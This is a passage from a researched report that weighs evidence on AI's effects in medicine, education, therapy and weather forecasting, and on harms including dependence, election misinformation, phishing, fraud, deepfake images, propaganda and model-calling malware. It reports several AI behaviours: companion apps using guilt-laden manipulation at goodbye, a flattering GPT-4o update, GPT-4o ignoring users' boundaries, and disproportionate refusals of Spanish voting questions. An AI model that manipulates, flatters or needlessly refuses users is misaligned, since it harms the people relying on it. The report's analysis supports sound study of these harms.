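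Staff time could cost far more than the model. In the study of errors, a typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, 1,000 visits would take 57 more hours of clinicians' time, or more than 11 hours for each failure prevented. In the randomised trial, a typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may be much less. Neither estimate includes the record system, training or coaching.

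The model may also save money. Patients in the AI group each spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost Penda only four cents a patient. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. The cost of preventing a failure depends much less on the model's price than on whether clinicians act on good advice and how long that takes them.

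### Helping tutors teach

Tutor CoPilot also advises a professional who makes the final decision. During an online maths lesson, a tutor can press a button to get several suggested replies to a pupil's mistake. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024) tested it from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils from nine schools in the southern United States. The tool used GPT-4, which was then at or near the frontier. The trial is still relevant to sub-frontier models because much cheaper models now do at least as well as GPT-4 on general benchmarks.

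The researchers gave access to a randomly chosen half of the tutors. Pupils passed the short quiz at the end of a lesson 66% of the time if their tutor had access and 62% if not. The gain was larger for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%. Tutors with access were more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and less likely to offer generic praise. Pupils' ratings of their tutors hardly changed, so satisfaction would again have been a poor measure.

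Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by a standardised maths test at the end of the year. This proved difficult because pupils kept moving between tutors with and without access, so most of them had a mixture. They switched their main measure to results from individual lessons, and found no significant improvement on the year-end test. They then estimated what a full year might achieve:

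- A pupil has 30 lessons, each with a 4-point higher chance of passing the quiz, which adds 1.2 passes.
- In earlier data, each pass went with a year-end score 0.02 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are).
- Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

Even this small gain depends on valuing a pass due to the tool as much as one a pupil achieves without it.

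The model cost $1,420 for 429 tutors over two months, or about $20 per tutor a year. The researchers contrast this with training programmes that cost thousands of dollars, but didn't compare the results. They name no funder, and one of them worked part-time with the tutoring company to build the tool into its platform.

### Letting pupils talk to the model

Trials of chatbots that teach pupils directly have had mixed results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial maths lessons gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Pupils gain about as much from the exercises without AI, so the programme as a whole helped, but there is little sign that the chatbot added anything.

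Pupils rarely used Khanmigo for help. The typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages contained only an answer or came from clicking a suggested prompt. A more capable tutor would have little effect on pupils who don't ask it anything.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger gain, from a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For about eight weeks in late 2025, teachers in half of the 48 classes built some of their maths lessons around a tutoring mode in Google's Gemini app. Pupils worked in pairs on shared devices, and the teacher then led a discussion. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

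Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. It also gave teachers in both groups the same training. The comparison still can't separate the model's effect from that of the tablets, pair work and lesson plans that came with it. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more than the others, which the average doesn't show.

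The teachers' role may be the main reason for the difference from Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. An experiment in Turkish schools likewise found that two set-ups of one model had very different effects on learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises structure. The study found only marginally significant gains on a later test, mainly on material pupils had practised, when the AI tutor was part of exercises they had to master before moving on.

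None of these results shows how an AI tutor compares with a good human one. Brazão (2026) registered a British trial, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, that should help, because one group will have expert human tutors and all pupils will take a standardised test.

### Therabot and the problem with waiting lists

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on older open-weight models, well below the frontier. They trained it on their own material, which was based on current best practice in psychotherapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot and others joined a waiting list.

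Among people who used Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Therabot may not have caused all of this improvement, because people often join a trial when they feel particularly bad and would have improved somewhat anyway. For example, if depression symptoms had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list over the same period, only 31 of the 51 percentage points would be due to having Therabot instead of waiting.

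Even that difference could overstate Therabot's benefit. People who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere, so those on a waiting list can do worse than those with no prospect of treatment. Therabot's users also got daily prompts to interact with it, and some may have felt better simply because they were asked about their mood every day. A trial could test this by giving the comparison group an app that sends the same prompts but has no therapy chatbot. Comparing Therabot with a general chatbot would show whether its special training helped.

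For many people, the real alternative to Therabot does resemble a waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. If the choice is between Therabot and no help, better results than a waiting list are useful evidence. But hundreds of millions of people already use free chatbots, so going without help is no longer the only alternative to seeing a therapist.

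A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the roughly 105 people who used Therabot came to serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, or almost 30,000 people in a service with a million users. The researchers warn that, without a clinician's oversight, chatbots like this can become dangerous for people in crisis.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

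In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would reach them, up to four weeks in advance. Farmers usually rely on past experience and word of mouth to judge when the rains will come, according to the University of Chicago, whose researchers worked with the ministry.

The forecasts combined historical data with two specialised weather models. One was NeuralGCM, an open-weight Google model that can run on a single laptop. The other came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. This blend was the most effective forecasting model that the University of Chicago team tested.

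The team chose its tests with farmers' decisions in mind, because a model can predict average rainfall well and still be of little use to someone who needs to know when to sow. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes scoring models on how well they predicted the start of the rains that matter for crops, using data from outside the models' training. The 2025 forecasts also captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's progress. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* quotes a ministry official as saying that the programme lets farmers plan with greater confidence.

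Accuracy and reach are only part of the case for benefit, however. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* says that the forecasts helped farmers decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops. To measure that help, researchers would need to know how many farmers read the message, believed it and did something different, and how their harvests turned out. With the same number of messages sent, the total benefit would be $7.6 million if one farmer in 100 made a better decision worth $20, and $76 million if one in ten did.

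The ministry could test whether the forecasts help by sending them to some randomly chosen areas a season before others, and then comparing sowing dates, yields and incomes. It would need to choose whole areas rather than individual farmers, because farmers who got a forecast would tell their neighbours. It should also run the comparison over several seasons, because one year of good forecasts wouldn't show how much harm a wrong one could do. A wrong forecast could lead millions of farmers to sow at the wrong time in the same week, whereas an AI tutor's mistake affects one pupil.

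### Would a stronger model have helped more?

None of these trials compared people given a weaker model with people given a stronger one. The Sierra Leone trial came closest, though it wasn't designed to make that comparison. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro for the last three, after an update. But every Gemini class switched at the same time and took the final test after using both models, so the results can't show how much the better model contributed. Google deliberately let classes use the latest version, as an ordinary school would.

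Penda could run such a comparison fairly easily, because AI Consult works with any general model. During the study of errors, the tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, recording the alerts it would have shown. Researchers could silently run several models on the same notes and ask doctors which alerts were best. That would show whether a stronger model gives better advice, but not whether clinicians would follow it or patients would recover sooner. A slower model might do worse in practice if its advice came too late to use.

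Measuring the effect on patients would be much harder. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. If it takes 139,000 patients to detect the benefit of having GPT-4o, and a stronger model would add half that benefit again, detecting the addition would take more than half a million. Both models would probably be out of date before the results were available. The randomised trial at Penda needed fewer than 10,000 patients, and *Nature Medicine* still didn't publish it until about a year after the last of them enrolled.

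## Finding harm in ordinary use

A chatbot can harm people even when nobody is misusing it. Some users, including children, grow dependent on it, get a bad reply in a crisis, or trust wrong advice. A school that introduces an AI tutor knows what improvement to look for, but these harms are harder to find because they mostly happen in private and to a small share of users. Researchers can use trials to measure common effects on ordinary users, court records to find rare and serious cases, and tests of answers to see how often a model gets things wrong.

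### A month of daily conversations

The most detailed trial of emotional dependence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The model was GPT-4o, which was already below the frontier when the paper came out in March 2025.

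The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three forms of chatbot and three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with a system prompt that made it more expressive. People talked about anything they liked, an assigned personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), or an assigned impersonal topic. Questionnaires measured the four outcomes below.

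| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice compared with text | Coefficient for daily time spent chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use (1 to 5) | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The differences between voice and text are small. Dependence scores early in the trial had a standard deviation of 0.73, so a difference of 0.11 is about 0.15 standard deviations. The link with time spent looks stronger. If the coefficients are per minute, as the paper's graphs suggest, ten more minutes of use a day was associated with a dependence score one point higher. But average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and few people used the chatbot that much more.

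The researchers assigned the form of chatbot at random, but people chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked for longer. The comparison between voice and text also adjusts for time spent, even though people talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and to the text version for 4.4. If longer use causes dependence, the adjusted comparison leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking.

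The kind of conversation also had small effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) but less dependent (by 0.06) than those who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. A developer who watches only for intimate conversations could therefore miss some people who come to rely on a chatbot.

Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all groups over the month. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

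The participants also differed from the users who raise the most concern. Their average age was 40, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner. Each received $100, according to an accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Those who had used companion chatbots before had dependence scores 0.12 points higher at the end of the study, though they may have differed from the others in many other ways.

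### Trials that included people without a chatbot

In an earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. The same effect could explain the fall in loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The 2024 analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it would have missed anyone who left because the chatbot upset them.

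A longer trial assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming. This is some evidence that companions are not inherently addictive. But with about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly three times the gap in dependence between voice and text.

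### Character.AI in court and in bankruptcy

Much of the public record about minors concerns Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second for the service, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. The company trained its own language models, but when it licensed its technology to Google in August 2024, it said it would also make more use of other developers' models. It is hard to establish how its models compared with the frontier, but a service with that much traffic had a strong reason to use small, cheap ones.

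In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February, after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed a product that drew children into intense attachments without adequate protection. Families in other states then filed their own lawsuits over deaths, self-harm and other injuries.

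In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a court decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. How well the restriction works depends on how accurately the company checks users' ages.

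Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reports that it expected to shut the platform down if nobody bought it. The bankruptcy is not evidence that the company's chatbots hurt people, although the lawsuits may have added to its troubles.

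*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for Character.ai's platform, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. Both sales still need court approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

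The sale includes 21 million user accounts. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. The company replies that it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and existing users need their chat histories. It also says the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

When disclosed in a lawsuit, these chat histories can also show exactly what a chatbot wrote and when, which no questionnaire would capture. If someone eventually deletes the minors' records, researchers will lose the best evidence about the group the lawsuits concern.

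### Wrong answers about voting

Wrong advice is easier to study than dependence when it can be checked against a correct answer. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers asked about 63 close races, taking their questions word for word from Google's popular autocomplete searches.

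*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

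NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in one answer, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines later than the real ones. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic objected that the nonprofit behind the test had run part of it through the API, where some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found similar results. The objection is reasonable in general, since an app may use a different system prompt and extra filters, but that comparison weakens it here.

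Refusals are another kind of failure. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% when they asked the same questions in English.

Error rates also depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. In the October test, only 5.1% of answers across all questions contained a clear factual error. The products can also change during a study. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that Google began replacing some written answers with lists of links in February 2026, partway through the center's tests.

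Estimating the harm from wrong answers also requires knowing how many people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, based on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If all of those conversations had been about voting logistics, and Claude had been wrong one time in three, about 170 in every 10,000 US conversations that day would have contained a wrong or outdated answer. The true number is surely lower, because many people asked about candidates. Some of those who got a wrong answer would have checked it or voted without trouble. Counting lost votes would require following the voters, which is much harder than grading answers.

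### Whether smaller models make more mistakes

Gardner's results are for products, so they don't show how a model's size affects its errors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, does name the models it tested in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In June 2026, it asked the default free models of six developers about voting in ten states, with web search switched on. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English and 150 in Spanish.

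| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

GPT-5.5, which was close to the frontier at the time, did best. Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash did nearly as well in English, and with 150 questions per model, the gap between the two could be due to chance. Gemini's lead over the other four models is too large to be chance. Having current information seems to matter as much as general ability. DeepSeek relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers, and Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

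These percentages probably overstate errors in everyday use, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. More than half of the faulty English answers were accurate but left out something a voter needed. The researchers also asked each question only once, and they entered the questions for Meta's model by hand in its app while using an API for the other models.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in medicine, using 5,000 realistic health conversations. A model marks each reply against criteria that doctors wrote. GPT-4.1 nano, then one of OpenAI's smallest models, scored higher than GPT-4o from the year before and cost 25 times less. But o3, a much stronger model, scored 60%, compared with GPT-4o's 32%. So an older, larger model isn't necessarily safer for a clinic than a new small one, though the clinic may still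 gain a lot from a stronger model.

For conversations with people in crisis, the evidence on model size is weaker, because retraining may explain part of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o. The OpenAI and MIT trial suggests that the same model can behave differently depending on how it is set up. Automated classifiers judged that GPT-4o ignored the user's boundaries in 14% of messages when it used the engaging voice and 3% when it used text. Some of that gap may come from the voice interrupting people. The neutral voice, which the researchers had told to be more professional, failed to offer support in about 13% of messages, versus 8% for the engaging voice.

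### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

People who are already lonely or in distress are more likely to seek out a chatbot, so finding more distress among its users doesn't prove that it made them feel worse. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users' own accounts, was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Loneliness may have led this person to the chatbot, the chatbot may have taken time away from friends, or both.

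Surveys have the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, and linked this to less contact with other people. But someone who has just lost a partner might see fewer people, feel worse and start using an AI companion, all because of the loss.

The effects may also differ from person to person. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system intensifies each user's existing emotional state. If that is right, a trial could find an average effect close to zero even if some people benefited a lot and others got much worse. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several studies that found growing emotional dependence in a subgroup of users.

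The problem is most serious for deaths. Suppose a service has a million teenage users, and five in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide in a typical year. About 50 of its users would die by suicide that year even if the service had no effect. If the service doubled the risk, about 100 would die, but nobody could tell from a count of lawsuits which case was true. Chat records are more helpful because they can show that a chatbot encouraged someone or ignored a plea for help, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

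The objection is strong against someone who compares users with non-users and blames the whole difference on chatbots, but much weaker against a complaint about a particular dangerous reply. People who call a crisis line are in distress before they call, and a bad reply can still make things worse. A developer that knows vulnerable people use its product has reason to take care with them, whether or not the product made them vulnerable.

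### Studies that could answer the objection

Randomised trials are the most direct way to find out whether ordinary use of a chatbot harms people. It would be wrong to give people in crisis a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them, but a developer can randomly assign users to two versions that both seem acceptable. For example, half of them could get a version that suggests a break after an hour. If those users were less lonely than the others three months later, the difference would probably be due to the suggestion. Researchers would have to compare everyone in each group, however long they had used the chatbot, because users choose how much time to spend on it, as they did in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

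Trials can't settle the question for the rarest harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled suicide risk in the example above, researchers would need to follow about 470,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 33 million per group.

Sudden changes in a service may be more useful for studying these harms. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats affected 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. Researchers could compare how well-being changed after November 2025 among people in each group who had previously used the service heavily. Both groups had chosen to use a chatbot, so that choice alone wouldn't explain a difference between them. Some 17-year-olds would have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any effect look smaller.

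Losing a companion can also hurt, and some users grieve when a developer replaces a familiar model. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects probably depend on how the loss happens. If 17-year-olds felt worse in the first week after the ban, that could be grief and wouldn't show that the chatbot had been good for them, so the study would have to run for months. OpenAI made another sudden change in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update, but that affected everyone at once and left no obvious comparison group.

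When researchers can't randomise who uses an AI companion, they can match users with similar non-users and follow both groups over time. *Disrupted Companionship* describes an analysis of this general kind that found increases in several forms of distressed expression among companion users. This design is more convincing than a single survey because it can show what people were like before they started using a companion, but it can't rule out that something else in their lives changed at the same time.

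Researchers can also judge a chatbot's conduct without tracing its effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These replies made people from the general population stay longer, so the effect doesn't depend on users already being in distress. *CoMPASS* tests how models respond to simulated users who have cut themselves off from other people and depend almost entirely on the chatbot. It argues that encouraging this isolation and dependence is wrong, whatever one concludes about companions in general. A developer can correct replies like these without proving that they harmed anyone. But the simulated conversations are deliberately extreme, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get such replies.

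## Finding deliberate misuse

Fraudsters, hackers and propagandists usually hide what they are doing, and a fake email or article rarely shows which model wrote it. If the abuser used a hosted model, the model's developer may have records of the use, and investigators sometimes find a model's name inside captured software. In many other cases, nobody outside the operation knows which model it used.

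Even when a model is named, a different one may have produced the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to another model. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests meant for its own Kimi models to Claude over ten days, so some people who thought they were using Kimi were getting answers from a closed model. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the model. The best experiments on misuse concern phishing.

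### Phishing emails from small models

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. An email about someone's own work is more convincing than one sent to thousands of people, but a criminal has to research each victim first. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open-weight models could do this work. The experiment was part of regular security training for 7,741 employees of a German university.

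The researchers used versions of Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all well below the frontier even when they came out, and ran them on a single data-centre graphics card. About half of the employees had public information online that the models could use. The table covers only those employees, whom the researchers randomly assigned to receive either personalised or generic emails.

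| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by a security researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by small models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%, counting emails that never arrived in the total for the 10.0%. But most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and nobody without such information received a personalised email. Among people with public information, 5.9% clicked on a generic email, so the small models' personalised emails did about 1.8 times as well. That comparison includes so few generic emails that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from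 the institute where some of the researchers work, gives a figure of 2.4.

Some of the remaining difference may be due to the emails' subjects. The personal emails were about topics such as conferences and research projects. One of the generic emails was a survey invitation, and the other was a password reset much like those the staff had seen in training.

The security researcher wrote much better emails than the small models, using the same public information. But each email took the researcher seven minutes, while the models needed about 45 seconds and $0.03. If the researcher's time is worth $30 an hour, each click cost about $14 by hand and 29 cents with the models. AI mainly added volume. A criminal with one important target would still do better to write the email personally, but a criminal who just needs some way into a large organisation can now send thousands of fairly good emails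 for about $100.

The click rates could be lower than they would be elsewhere, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. They could also be too high, because the university let the emails past its spam filter, but that probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. Not every click would lead to a successful attack, because some people would stop before typing in a password and a second login check would protect others.

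Some evidence suggests that stronger models match skilled people at spear phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models available. 54% of recipients clicked on its personalized emails, the same share as for an email by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same results.

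But this experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so the true rate for Claude could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, whereas the security researcher at the German university wrote a separate email to each person. And the participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably explains why so many clicked. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference between the 54% and the small models' 10% to the better model.

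A third experiment involved older people, whom criminals often target. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. Meta's models, which were behind the frontier, wrote 91 of the emails and got eight clicks, while OpenAI's wrote 33 and got none. This shows that a model needn't be the best available to fool people. It doesn't show that Meta's models are better at phishing than OpenAI's, because the emails were about different things.

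### How much money is at stake

Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing a total of nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. These figures cover all online fraud and don't show how much of it involved AI or which models were used.

Trends in reported phishing don't establish how much AI adds to the losses either. Reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues, but ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so at least part of the rise must have other causes. To estimate AI's contribution, investigators would need to know, for a sample of cases, how the criminals wrote their messages and how many victims they would have reached without a model.

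In a 2026 case, Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which charged users for messages. In two weeks in April, more than 4,700 fake profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired workers for video calls to reassure users who had become suspicious. A small model from another company suggested short replies for these workers to send.

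Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At 30 seconds per message, that work would have taken nearly 250 people working full time. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the studio used or how much money the victims lost. A much weaker model might have done almost as well, since short, friendly messages don't require much ability, but nobody has tested this.

### Sexual images made without consent

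In the best-known case of AI-made sexual images, the product was easy to identify because it published the images itself. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often as replies to the women's own posts. Some of the images showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, out of 4.4 million images in total. Both estimates suggest that people used Grok's image feature in large part to make sexualised images.

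The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images, or 0.5% of the total, appeared to show children. This estimate is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. Consent is a larger uncertainty, because the Center looked at the finished images but not at the requests behind them. Its estimate of 3 million therefore includes some images of invented people and perhaps some that people made of themselves.

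Regulators reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later and then ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

xAI changed the product in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not forbid them. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal. These measures did not work fully at first. Reuters reported in early February that Grok had still produced sexualised images for its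 journalists, even when they said that the person in the photo did not consent.

How Grok ranks among image models matters little here, because much weaker models could already do this. The DeepNude app did it in 2019, and a market of "nudify" apps has grown since. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers of these apps and services had more than 24 million visitors in total in September 2023. It attributed the growth mainly to open-source image models. The best known of these, Stable Diffusion, was small enough to run on a gaming computer. Operators seldom disclose which model their app uses, so in most cases it is unknown.

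In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The visits show that demand was large well before the Grok case, though not how many images people made.

Without Grok, some of its users would presumably have used one of these apps. But Grok was free, was already built into a large social network, and posted the image to an audience that often included the victim. Many users would probably not have looked for a separate app. The ability itself was already years old, so in terms of the earlier estimate, Grok mainly increased the number of people reached and the number of uses.

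### Covert influence campaigns

Propagandists also use open-weight models. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network that had set up at least 200 fake news sites since March, was running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own computers. Llama 3 came out in April 2024 and was well below the frontier by 2025. Recorded Future had previously found signs of OpenAI's models in the network's articles, so CopyCop seems to have switched from a stronger hosted model to a weaker one that it controlled.

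This fits with the persuasion experiments described earlier, in which fairly small models did well. It also shows that the model added volume. An editor can easily rewrite a news story with a political slant, but only so many in a day. A model can produce enough stories to fill hundreds of sites, although that doesn't guarantee readers.

Hosted models are still popular for influence operations. Anthropic's report describes nine, all of which used Claude. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, supported by more than 250 fake accounts on X. The sites took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. Most articles drew little visible reaction from real readers.

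State media backed the operations with the largest real audiences. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a local radio station that already had listeners. The French agency would probably have gained more from a single popular radio station than from a better model.

Anthropic often sees such operations while they are still preparing their material, and it has stopped some before they could build an audience. Its cases therefore look less successful than they might have become. Anthropic can follow the content after it leaves Claude only through public sources.

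### Malware that calls a model

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported malware that used a language model during an attack. Officials received it in emails that appeared to come from a government ministry. Once on a computer, the malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, and ran the commands the model wrote in reply. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

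Alibaba had released the model in November 2024, and by July 2025 it was far behind the best coding models. It was good enough for the attack because the commands only collected files and basic information about the computer. A programmer could have written them in advance. Generating them during the attack may have helped the attackers because the commands can then vary, which makes them harder for security software to recognise. The number of computers the malware infected is not publicly known.

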